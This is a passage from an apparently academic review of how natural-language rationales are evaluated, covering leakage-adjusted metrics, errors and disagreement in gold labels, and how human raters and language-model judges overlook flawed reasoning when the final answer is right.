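| Human | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Joint, written before the answer | −7.1 | −15.8 |
| Joint, written for an answer | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| Two-stage, written before the answer | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Two-stage, written for an answer | 10.3 | 6.7 |

Rationales written for a given answer scored higher in every comparison. Text written to support an answer should help an observer guess it, so the higher scores don't show that the text describes how the model reached that answer. The answers were also the model's own choices, which Hase and colleagues had good reason to use. If the gold label is A and the model answers B, a measure of similarity to human rationales would give a higher score to a defence of A, which doesn't explain what the model did.

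Crowdworkers also rated the rationales from 1 to 5. LAS did not predict these ratings well, and the best predictor was whether the rationale leaked its label. On SNLI, ratings averaged 3.21 for leaking rationales and 3.02 for the rest. The difference is small, and better rationales may leak more often, so it doesn't prove that raters reward restating the label. But it does mean a high rating is poor evidence that a rationale adds anything to the answer.

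LAS has trouble when nearly everything leaks. If 97% of rationales leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score, and if all of them do, there is no score. It also puts a bare restatement in the same group as a full explanation that happens to name the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, instead try to ignore the leaking words and measure what the rest of the rationale contributes:

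RORA = H(label | question) − H(label | question and rationale, without the leaking parts)

H is again uncertainty, here a trained model's uncertainty about the label. The leaking parts are hard to cut out cleanly, so the method has three steps. A small model learns to guess the label from the rationale alone, and the words it relies on most count as suspect. A second model rewrites the suspect words to fit each possible label, while the question and the correct label stay the same. Finally, an evaluating model learns to predict the correct label from all of these versions, with a penalty for relying on clues that work in only some of them. The score is the average of

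log p(label | question, rationale) − log p(label | question)

where the first probability comes from the evaluating model and the second from a model that sees only the question. If a rationale raises the probability of the right label from 0.5 to 0.7, it scores log(0.7 / 0.5), or about 0.34.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on ECQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They compared human rationales with versions designed to leak the answer.

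| Rationale | StrategyQA: RORA | StrategyQA: LAS | ECQA: RORA | ECQA: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.115 | 0.024 | 1.30 | 0.365 |
| Human, with the answer added | 0.119 | undefined | 1.33 | 0.373 |
| Question restated with the answer | 0.043 | 0.131 | 0.325 | 0.425 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | undefined | 0.025 | 0.506 |

On ECQA, rationales that contained only the answer had the highest LAS score but a RORA score near zero. Adding the answer to a human rationale barely changed its RORA score. The bladder sentence belongs in the third row, so its RORA score would probably be low but not zero. The human rationales in CoS-E scored 0.398, only slightly higher than restatements of the question.

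RORA also ranked rationales by four language models in the same order as human raters did, with GPT-4 first. For single rationales, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV, an earlier automatic measure. The raters had judged whether each rationale supported the label and how much it added beyond a restatement, which is close to what RORA is meant to measure. RORA doesn't check whether a rationale is true. The four models also had both the question and the answer when they wrote their rationales, so GPT-4's high score shows that it can supply useful facts for a given answer. RORA measures label support better because it discounts leakage, but it can't show whether GPT-4 would have used those facts to answer the question.

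### Claims that need the model's own answer

| Claim | Can ratings of gold-conditioned rationales support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can write good reasons for known answers | Yes | A check for restatement |
| It does so better than another writer | Yes | Both must explain the same labels |
| It knows the right answers | No | Its own answers |
| Its reasons are good when it answers unaided | No | Its own answers and rationales, including wrong ones |
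| Its reasons reflect what led it to the answer | No | Its own answers and rationales, and a test of faithfulness |

The first two claims are enough for some purposes. Someone who wants explanations to go with an answer key, or a cheaper way to build a dataset like ECQA, already has the correct answers and only needs good reasons for them. A student reading the answer key doesn't need to know what GPT-3 would have chosen.

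Someone who asks a model a question without knowing the answer could be misled by a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend studying explanations of incorrect predictions for this reason. GPT-3 got 123 of the 250 CommonsenseQA items wrong, but their ratings don't show whether its reasons for those wrong answers would have been convincing, because on all 123 items it was explaining the correct answer.

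## What if the gold label is wrong or not the only defensible answer?

Those 123 items count as GPT-3 errors only because its answers differ from the dataset's gold labels. Researchers who use a gold label to prompt the model, choose items or inform raters assume that it is the only right answer. If "couch" is as defensible as "bed", a rater who learns that the answer is "bed" may penalise a sound rationale for "couch". If "bed" is wrong, a rater told to treat it as correct may praise a bad rationale.

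A wrong or disputable gold label affects ratings of label support least, since they don't depend on whether the label is right. Some human rationales, however, are written on the assumption that only the gold answer is defensible. The ECQA rationales of Aggarwal and colleagues rule out every other option, so they include a bad argument whenever a second option is defensible.

Label errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 10% of a dataset's gold labels are wrong and the model's mistakes are unrelated to them. A model that is right 60% of the time will contradict a correct gold label on 36% of items (0.4 × 0.9) and correctly contradict a wrong one on 6% (0.6 × 0.1). Leaving aside items where both are wrong, about one in seven of the answers marked wrong is right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, both figures are 9%, so half of the answers marked wrong are right.

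### Wrong labels in e-SNLI-VE

Real datasets can have far more errors than that. e-SNLI-VE, the photo-based dataset in *e-ViL*, inherited its labels from SNLI, which uses captions instead of photos. In one example, the premise was that a man and a woman are getting married, and the hypothesis was that they are inside a church. The label was neutral because the caption doesn't mention where they are. But other captions for the same photo mention sunlight and an open-air wedding, so the photo contradicts the hypothesis. A rater shown the old label would have learned that "they are standing outdoors" defends a wrong answer.

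Kayser and colleagues checked 535 items and found that 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong. They then had three crowdworkers relabel each neutral item in the validation and test sets, which changed 39% of those labels to entailment or contradiction. Neutral items made up a third of each set, so about 13% of all labels in these sets changed. The researchers didn't relabel the entailment and contradiction items because the reported error rate for those was below 1%.

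The 39% shows what can happen when researchers reuse labels after changing what people see. It isn't an estimate of the error rate in SNLI, whose annotators chose their labels for the captions. The rationales had the same problem, and Kayser and colleagues judged 36% of e-SNLI's rationales incorrect when they first attached them to the photos.

Relabelling didn't settle every item either. When three of the researchers labelled 100 items themselves, all three agreed on only 54.

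*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) found more disagreement when people labelled items with a photo than with its caption, even though a photo usually contains more information. The same five people labelled 225 items that SNLI labels neutral, first with the caption and later with the photo. All five agreed on 105 items with the caption and on 92 with the photo. Disagreement rose on 85 items and fell on 63.

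People were also fairly confident when they disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 6, their confidence averaged about 4.7 on items that split them three to two and 5.4 on unanimous ones. A rater's confidence that the gold label is right or wrong is therefore weak evidence about whether other people could defend a different answer.

### Four annotators judge one another's reasons

Human label variation occurs when people choose different labels for valid reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, tried to separate this variation from mistakes. Their 500 items came from MNLI, a dataset like SNLI but with sentences from many kinds of text. The annotators were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics.

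In the first round, four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 pairs of a label and a reason. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know", which gave 7,732 judgments.

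Authors approved 88.6% of their own pairs. Peers approved 82.8%, where approval means that at least two of the other three annotators said "yes". The rates differed by label:

| Label | Pairs | Approved by the author | Approved by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 554 | 84% | 81% |
| Neutral | 977 | 94% | 88% |
| Contradiction | 402 | 82% | 74% |

Before the second round, items had an average of 1.76 different labels. The average fell to 1.50 when counting only labels with a reason that its author still approved, and to 1.28 when counting only labels with a reason that peers approved. So many items still had more than one acceptable label after annotators had read everyone's reasons and rejected the weak ones.

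These rates don't carry over to ordinary data. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from ChaosNLI, a collection of items whose original annotators had disagreed on the label. A random sample of MNLI would presumably contain fewer disputes.

In one example of the judging, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece because marginal costs are very low. The hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

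| Label | Author | Reason | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | no | no | no | no |
| Neutral | 1 | The text gives only the low end of the price | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutral | 3 | The text gives no maximum price | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contradiction | 2 | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5" | no | no | yes | yes |

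Annotators 2 and 4 both rejected their own reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave a reason for it still approves their own reason. By that rule, entailment and contradiction are errors here, and only neutral is valid. But annotators 3 and 4 approved the reason for contradiction, although one had chosen neutral and the other entailment. That is enough for peer approval, but Wiegreffe and colleagues required unanimity.

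Judges 3 and 4 evidently could approve a reason for a label they hadn't chosen. The judges split on another item, where the premise says that students of human misery can savor its sadness and the hypothesis says that they will be delighted by it. Judges 1 and 2 approved only the reason for entailment, that savoring implies delight, while Judges 3 and 4 approved only the two reasons for neutral.

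Both neutral reasons received two approvals out of four votes, but only one passed peer approval, which excludes the writer's own vote. Annotator 1 had written the one that passed and now rejected it, while two of the three peers approved it. Annotator 3 had written the other and still approved it, but only one of the three peers did. With so few judges, whether a label counts as acceptable can depend on whose vote the rule excludes.

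It's also unclear how many of the labels that annotators withdrew were mistakes. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) trained two small models on VariErr's labels, with and without the withdrawn ones, and compared their predictions with the labels of 100 crowdworkers on other items. Removing the withdrawn labels made the match worse. This doesn't show that those labels were right, since removing minority labels makes it harder to match a divided crowd even if the labels are errors.

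Researchers also can't tell which labels are defensible by checking whether a model can write a reason for them. Zuo and colleagues told four models that they could decline to explain a label they couldn't reasonably justify, but three of the four gave reasons for all three labels on essentially every item.

### The judge matters as much as the item

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, estimated how much VariErr's judgments depended on the item, the judge and the author of the reason. They modelled the log-odds that a judge approves a pair as

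log-odds of approval = average + author + judge + item + author–judge pairing

The last term captures whether particular judges tend to approve particular authors' reasons. The typical approval rate in this model is about 90%. The table converts the estimated spread of each term into approval rates, with the other terms held at their average:

| Source of variation | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
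|---|---|---|
| Judge | 76% | 97% |
| Item | 78% | 96% |
| Author–judge pairing | 86% | 94% |
| Author | 89% | 92% |

Whether a reason was approved depended about as much on the judge as on the item, and hardly at all on who wrote it. In one item, Tommy brings a picture down "on his head", and it's unclear whose head that is. Judge 3 approved all five reasons for it, which between them defended all three labels, while Judge 4 approved none, including their own. Four judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ, but a study with three raters per item could easily get a different average with different raters.

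Self-approval may explain some of the pairing effect, because in 4 of the 16 pairings people judged their own reasons, which they approved more often. The effect is therefore not clear evidence that judges favor authors who read items as they do. Chew and colleagues add that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same guidelines, so the researchers treat the pattern as evidence for human label variation, not proof.

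They also compared items with one acceptable label to ambiguous ones, where judges had approved reasons for more than one label. On ambiguous items, the odds that an annotation departed from the consensus were nine times as high, but the odds that annotators rejected their own reasons were about a third lower. Chew and colleagues infer that annotators found their own readings coherent even when others disagreed. Part of this result follows from how items were classified, though, because an annotator who stands by an unusual label makes the item count as ambiguous, while one who rejects it may leave the item with only one acceptable label.

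*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* also gives evidence that the disagreement isn't just carelessness. A classifier correctly identified which of VariErr's four annotators had written a label and reason 57% of the time from a single example, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 examples by the same annotator.

Some disagreements are about what the labels mean. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the reasons in VariErr and a similar dataset, LiveNLI, by kind of reasoning. In one LiveNLI item, the premise describes an author's hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One crowdworker chose neutral because it's unclear from the text whether they were. Another chose contradiction, explaining, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic."

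Both reasons point to missing information, which supports neutral under the usual definitions. A rater who applies those definitions should give the second reason a low score for label support, but one who treats every unsupported statement as false may find it acceptable. Neither rater disputes what the premise says, and telling them which label is gold wouldn't resolve the difference.

Such cases seem to be the exception. Hong and colleagues found that annotators who used the same kind of reasoning usually chose the same label. Annotators who chose the same label were less consistent in their reasoning, so people who agree on a gold label may not accept the same rationale for it.

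### An untested measure of disagreement bias

None of these analyses reports how often VariErr's judges approved reasons for the label they had chosen, compared with reasons for other labels. *EVADE* leaves the peer judgments for future work, and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a shared task on learning from disagreement, uses only the first round. That comparison would directly test for disagreement bias, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues have released the data needed to make it.

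On the newspaper item, peers approved 2 out of 2 reasons for the label they had chosen and 6 out of 10 for other labels. This gap is misleading as a measure of bias, because every judge approved both neutral reasons, including the two who had chosen something else. The whole gap comes from the reasons for entailment and contradiction, which no peer had chosen and which may have been worse.

The table of approval rates by label has the same ambiguity. Peers most often approved reasons for the neutral label, which was also the label they had chosen most often. They may have favored their own label, or neutral may have been the best answer to more of these items.

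A sound test would compare judgments of the same reason by peers who had chosen its label and peers who hadn't, and adjust for how strict each judge is. But people change their minds, so a label from months earlier is an imperfect record of what a judge believes while judging. Annotator 1, for example, chose neutral for the item about misery in the first round but approved only the reason for entailment in the second. And if the two groups still differed, some of the difference could reflect real flaws that only the skeptical judges had noticed.

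### What to do with disputed items

Researchers running a rating study have to decide which labels count as acceptable, and they should do this before anyone rates a rationale. Otherwise the rationale can influence the decision, as in the experiment by Palta and colleagues. Ideally, the people who check the labels should not be the ones who later rate the rationales.

If the checkers agree that a gold label is wrong, as in the wedding example, researchers should correct it. They also have to discard any gold-conditioned rationale for the old label, because the model wrote it to explain the wrong answer.

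If more than one label is defensible, it makes sense to accept them all. A model that explains its own answers shouldn't lose credit for choosing "couch" if checkers find it as good as "bed", and correct-only evaluation should keep that item. With gold-conditioned rationales, the model can explain each accepted label. The number of accepted labels depends on the rule for accepting them, as VariErr's averages of 1.76, 1.50 and 1.28 show, so a study needs to report which rule it used and who applied it.

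Dropping disputed items is reasonable when the question is how well a model explains clear answers, but it can remove much of the data. Keeping only the items on which all five people agreed would have removed 120 of Riedler and colleagues' 225 items with captions. The remaining items also wouldn't be a representative sample, the same problem as in Saha and colleagues' study.

For comparisons between models, it's usually better to keep the disputed items and report them separately. Suppose a quarter of the items are disputed. Two models both score 0.72 on the clear items, but one scores 0.60 on the disputed items and the other 0.40. Their overall averages are 0.69 and 0.64, which looks like a small general difference in quality. The separate scores show that the whole difference comes from the disputed items, where raters may have been objecting to the answer. Researchers could then check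 whether the second model's rationales are worse or whether it more often chose answers the raters disagreed with.

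## Do people and model judges overlook bad reasoning when the answer is right?

A rater who accepts an answer can also accept a bad rationale for it, which is the opposite of disagreement bias. For example, someone who believes that Danny was in bed may not notice that the rationale for "bed" ignores his flight.

Making the stated label the same as the gold label, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did with GPT-3, doesn't stop raters from overlooking bad reasoning. It removes the answers they would object to, so every rationale supports an answer they have good reason to accept. Research on belief bias suggests that people check arguments least carefully in this situation. Evaluating rationales only when the model's answer is correct has the same weakness.

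A right answer can make comparisons between models unfair because bad rationales have more room than good ones for their ratings to rise. Suppose good rationales are rated 0.8, and bad ones that should be rated 0.2 are rated 0.5 because the answer is right. A model with 90% good rationales should average 0.74, and one with 60% good rationales should average 0.56. Their actual averages are 0.77 and 0.68, so the difference between them is half as large as it should be.

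### Flawed solutions with valid answers

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, measured this error with mathematics problems, where it is easier to tell whether a step follows than in everyday questions. They took sound solutions to problems from grade-school to competition level and introduced one of four flaws into each, but kept the final answer correct.

| Flaw | What Sun and colleagues did | Solutions |
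|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Removed an essential step from the solution | 228 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing premise | Removed a fact from the problem, so that the solution relies on something the problem doesn't state | 258 |
| Circular argument | Had a language model rewrite the solution to assert the answer without deriving it | 256 |

In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. The flawed solution states that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then concludes, "So, Henry traveled 25 miles between his first and second stops." The answer is right, but the solution omits the step of subtracting 15 from 40.

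Graders gave each solution 0 to 3 points, with 3 for a solution without flaws. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less. For comparison, graders also saw sound solutions and solutions with both wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. The graders did not receive the correct answers, but they could work them out.

The human graders were 195 people in the United States. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions to other problems, earning $10 plus 10 cents for every item they got right. The table compares them with two of the nine models in the study. "At least" marks the lowest score among all nine models.

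| | Problems solved | Sound solutions graded correctly | Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | Valid answer, flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT 5 | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% | 83.4% |

People gave full marks to 25.5% of the flawed solutions with valid answers and 19.7% of those with wrong answers. The difference of about 6 points is only a rough estimate of how much a valid answer helps, because the two groups had different flaws. A language model wrote the solutions with wrong answers and had to make a plausible mistake in them, such as an arithmetic error. People may find such mistakes easier to spot than a missing step.

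The participants could clearly tell sound solutions from flawed ones. They gave sound solutions full marks 83.1% of the time, while someone who picked one of the four grades at random would do so only 25% of the time. The 74.5% would be little evidence of this by itself, since random grading would give a flawed solution less than full marks 75% of the time.

However, they were close to chance on solutions with a missing step. Some may have noticed the gap and thought it acceptable to skip something obvious. The grading guide listed "logical leaps" as a fault, but none of its six examples showed one. Rationales for everyday questions often leave out steps. For example, "A frisbee floats on air" doesn't say why a frisbee in play is more likely to be in the air than in a park. Readers have to fill in the connection, and those who know the answer may do so without noticing it was missing.

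The models did much worse on this kind of solution than on any other task. GPT o1, the weakest, graded only 25.2% of them correctly. Most models recognised circular arguments, many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, though, because people graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse.

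### Does the right answer cause the mistake?

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the problem to answer confirmation bias. A model judge works out the answer itself, sees the same answer at the end of the solution, and treats the match as evidence that the reasoning is sound.

The models' written reasoning often fits this description. When DeepSeek R1 graded the solution about Henry, it wrote that the 15 miles were missing but that the student must have used them "internally", and it gave full marks. Such excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its grade, and the model that classified these texts agreed with human labels only about 74% of the time.

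Some of the supposed mistakes are also debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution bases its answer of 20 trucks on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. But the solution does include the statement that 20, when doubled to represent the cars, completes the set of 60, which checks the answer without deriving it.

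Sun and colleagues then studied four open-weight models, training a simple classifier to tell sound solutions from flawed ones by a model's internal activity. For GPT-oss-20B, the classifier was right about 89% of the time on solutions the model had graded correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions the model had accepted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's verdict was correct in every training case. The classifier may simply have learned to detect the verdict, in which case it would fail wherever the verdict was wrong. A classifier trained on all the cases, including those with wrong verdicts, also struggled with the accepted flawed solutions, which is harder to explain this way.

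The most direct test changed only the model's internal record of the answer. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and raised the final answer by one, making it wrong. They ran the model on this version and saved its internal activity at the position of the answer. They then ran it on the original solution, but replaced the activity at that position with the saved activity, a technique called patching. The text still contained the valid answer, but the model processed it as if the answer were wrong. The table shows how often the verdict changed from correct to incorrect:

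| Model | Wrong answer in the text | Patched in all layers | Patched in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The valid answer was therefore one of the causes of these verdicts, but the experiment doesn't show that it kept graders from noticing the flaw. A grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer even if it notices no other flaw. In one example, GPT-oss-20B rejected a patched algebra solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and still didn't object to the empty reasoning. To show that a right answer makes graders miss flaws, researchers would have to compare how often graders identify the same flaw when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

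That comparison would also help settle a dispute over terms. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) argues that overlooking a fallacy is an error of ability, not a bias. It counts a judge as biased only if the verdict changes with something irrelevant while the quality of the response stays the same. Hiding the answer might help a judge that misses a gap only when the answer is right, but it won't help one that misses the gap whatever the answer.

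Process reward models, which are trained to score a solution step by step, don't solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues found that one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of those with correct answers, and only 49% of those with a missing step. The researchers suspect the training data is the cause. Developers often label a step as good if another model can continue from it to the right answer, and a strong model can do that even when a step is missing.

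### Model judges that have the answer

Many researchers now use language models in place of human raters, and some give these judges the correct answer, partly because a judge without it may be persuaded by the reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to factual questions, of which only 23.2% were correct. The small model Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate instead fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when it saw the reasoning. A judge that has the correct answer doesn't need to infer it from the reasoning, but it may check the reasoning less carefully.

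Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, use a judge of this kind. They have a model answer each question 16 times with written reasoning, and keep the 10% of responses in which it was most confident. Confidence here is the average probability of the least likely tenth of the words or word fragments in a response. GPT-4o-mini then receives the question, the full response, the correct answer and a scoring guide. It scores the reasoning from 1 to 5 on coherence, usefulness, factuality and "faithfulness", which here means internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. With s as the score for each quality,

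reasoning score = average of (s − 1) / 4

Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 therefore give 0.75. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average over a sample of the confident responses, usually multiplied by 100.

The judge had the correct answer but didn't approve all the reasoning that reached it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two models each had an accuracy of 63.6% but scored 94.0 and 77.5 for reasoning. Among its most confident responses across six benchmarks, Phi-4-Reasoning was right slightly more often than a small DeepSeek model, 79.3% to 77.1%, but its reasoning score was much lower, 69.7 to 88.5. Many of Phi-4-Reasoning's correct answers came with what Pathak and colleagues call degenerate reasoning, an obvious flaw that is easier to catch than a missing step.

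To validate the judge, Pathak and colleagues compared its scores with those of 10 human annotators on 500 samples. The scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time, but two people choosing from five scores at random would be that close 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is better evidence that the judge ranks reasoning much as people do. However, errors that people and the judge share would not lower either figure, and the participants in the mathematics study also gave full marks to many flawed solutions with correct answers.

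Other researchers don't give the judge reference material. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) gives it only the question and the reasoning, because the judge is meant to assess whether the reasoning is coherent and leads to a defensible answer, not to check facts against a source.

### Do judges notice nonsense?

CALM, a collection of bias tests for model judges (Ye et al., 2025), includes one for "fallacy oversight." A judge compares two responses that both reach the correct answer, one clearer than the other. A language model then rewrites the clearer response so that its reasoning is nonsense but its conclusion stays the same. A judge that reads the reasoning should now prefer the unchanged response.

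Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test on 500 items with newer judges. Some verdicts change by chance when a judge sees the same prompt twice, so their measure corrects for this:

overlooked flaws = share of verdicts that stayed the same − share that change on a plain repetition

GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 38% of its verdicts after the rewrite and changed 3% on a repetition, so it overlooked about 35 flaws per 100.

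| Judge | Overlooked flaws per 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 |

Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, these judges rarely missed the flaws, but the flaws were obvious. One rewritten response brings unicorn horns and the riddle of the Sphinx into its calculation of a magazine's price. The judge could also compare it with a sensible response, which a rater scoring one rationale at a time cannot do. The results are compatible with the much higher error rates that Sun and colleagues found, because a model can recognise nonsense and still accept a solution that skips a step.

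### Changing the reference answer

Adding the reference answer, removing it or replacing it with a false one shows more directly how it affects a judge. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest such experiment to a rating study. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions without a solution, with the official solution, and with a false one.

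The official solutions brought the models' marks closer to those of human markers. False solutions made the marks less accurate, which Yeadon and colleagues take as evidence that the models follow whatever reference they receive. However, the models still ranked the answers in much the same order. For example, a false reference that lowered marks of 4, 3 and 2 to 3, 2 and 1 would make them less accurate without changing their order. This suggests that comparisons of reasoning may be more robust than absolute scores, although the physics marks covered answers as well as reasoning.

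The human markers also had the reference answer, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the models the same information. Agreement would also have improved if the reference made both the markers and the models more lenient towards poor working.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges can fail to defer to a reference answer even when told to use it. The judges only had to say whether an answer was correct according to the reference. The researchers replaced some references with false ones, such as the name of a different goalkeeper, and wrote answers to match. The most common failure across judges was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

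The judges were evidently relying on their own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, accuracy hardly fell. That reliance may explain the difference from the physics results, since a judge is more likely to follow the reference on a calculation it is uncertain about than on a fact it has learned. Giving a judge the gold label therefore doesn't guarantee that it will grade by it, which resembles the problem with human raters who are told to pretend that an answer is correct.

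The effect of a reference also depends on how many good responses a task allows. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared two tasks. In the first, each question had one correct answer. Judges given that answer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 0.919, compared with 0.852 when given background knowledge instead and 0.645 when given neither. Part of the advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference. In the second task, judges looked for errors in summaries of articles, and giving them a reference summary instead of the article did not help. They scored 0.552 with the reference summary and 0.565 with neither the summary nor the article, and the reference led them to object to correct sentences.

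Rationales have features of both tasks, because a gold label may settle which answer is right, but many different reasons can support it. A judge given a human rationale as a reference could penalise a good reason for differing from it. On disputed questions, a judge given a single gold label could penalise a good answer in the same way.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent passes to software tools. It also changed one value in the reference to a wrong one. Judges did best when they had a reference and their extended reasoning was turned off, so the benefit came from the reference rather than from more reasoning. Relying on the reference is efficient for checking values, but a judge of rationales is supposed to assess the reasoning.

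Judges may be less biased if they have to record evidence before scoring. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, labelled summaries with their true source, the wrong source or a meaningless badge, and found that the labels changed both the judges' verdicts and their explanations. The labels had less effect when judges first had to write down evidence with quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them. Because the labels were about who had written a summary, not whether an answer was right, it is unclear whether the method would also stop judges from excusing poor reasoning when the answer is correct.

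### From model judges to people

In the study by Sun and colleagues, people and models both had the most trouble with flawed reasoning that led to a valid answer. People's accuracy was 8.6 points lower on these solutions than on sound ones, while GPT 5's was at least 38.9 points lower. Both also had difficulty with missing steps.

People and models may also overlook bad reasoning for different reasons. People spent less time grading solutions than solving problems, whereas the models wrote more when grading flawed solutions with valid answers than when solving problems. Haste may explain why a crowdworker who spends 30 seconds on a pair of rationales misses an error, but it doesn't fully explain why a model accepts a bad solution after a long check. More time or better pay might therefore help people in a way that longer reasoning doesn't help models.

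The experiments with reference answers provide even less evidence about people. Sun and colleagues didn't give their participants the correct answers, and all of Yeadon and colleagues' human markers had them, so neither study shows how an answer key changes human grading. An answer key could make people careless, because they can match the answer and stop reading. It could also help them, because they can concentrate on the steps instead of solving the problem.

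A model and a person can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons that models and human experts gave for preferring one response to another. In one example, the task was to write short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second response, partly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. The model o3-mini chose the same response, but it cited the emojis and clear labels and gave none of the experts' four reasons, while o3 gave three. The best of the 19 models in the study matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons on average.

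## What should raters be shown and asked?

Raters can also give the same score for different reasons. One may mark down the couch rationale because it ignores the flight, and another because they would have answered "bed". Researchers can separate these objections by changing what raters see, what they judge and in what order.

The table compares the main protocols. The model explains its own answer in all of them except the one with gold-conditioned rationales.

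| Protocol | What the rater sees | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label only | Question, model's answer, rationale | The influence of an answer key | Rejection of answers that look wrong; persuasion by wrong answers | The rationale supports the answer, or the rater likes the answer |
| Stated label with a warning | The same, with a request to ignore whether the answer is right | Some disagreement bias, if raters comply | Any disagreement they can't set aside | The rationale supports the stated label |
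| Gold-conditioned rationale | Question, gold label, rationale for it | Most disagreement, since few labels are wrong | Disputed gold labels; leniency towards right answers | The model can justify a given correct answer |
| Correct-only evaluation | Question, gold label, rationale, only where the model was right | Most disagreement | The same leniency; different questions for each model | The model's reason is good when its answer is right |
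| Gold label beside the model's own rationale | Question, correct answer, rationale for any answer | Persuasion by wrong answers | Disagreement bias, probably at its strongest | The rationale supports the correct answer |
| Hidden label | Question and rationale; the rater guesses the model's answer | Reactions to a displayed label | The rater's own answer; label leakage | People can tell what the model answered |
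| Answer, read, answer again | Question, then rationale | Opinions about quality | Lucky guesses; questions people already know | The rationale corrected people's answers |
| Rate first, reveal afterwards | Question, stated label and rationale, then the gold label | The key's influence on the first rating | The rater's own knowledge of the answer | The rationale supports the stated label |

### Warning raters that the answer may be wrong

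The simplest rating task does nothing to stop raters who disagree with a label from letting that affect how they judge the explanation. *WT5?!* (2020), which describes a model that explains its own predictions, showed raters the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. Five people rated each of 100 examples per dataset. Every batch included a question with a known answer to catch careless raters, but this check would not catch a careful rater who disagreed with the label.

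The form in *REV* is similar, but its instructions also warn raters that the answer may be wrong and tell them to ignore this. Raters read a CommonsenseQA question, an answer and a rationale, and decided whether the rationale justified the answer. If they chose "yes", they also rated how much information the rationale added, from none (0) to enough (3). A rationale scored −1 if most of its three raters chose "no".

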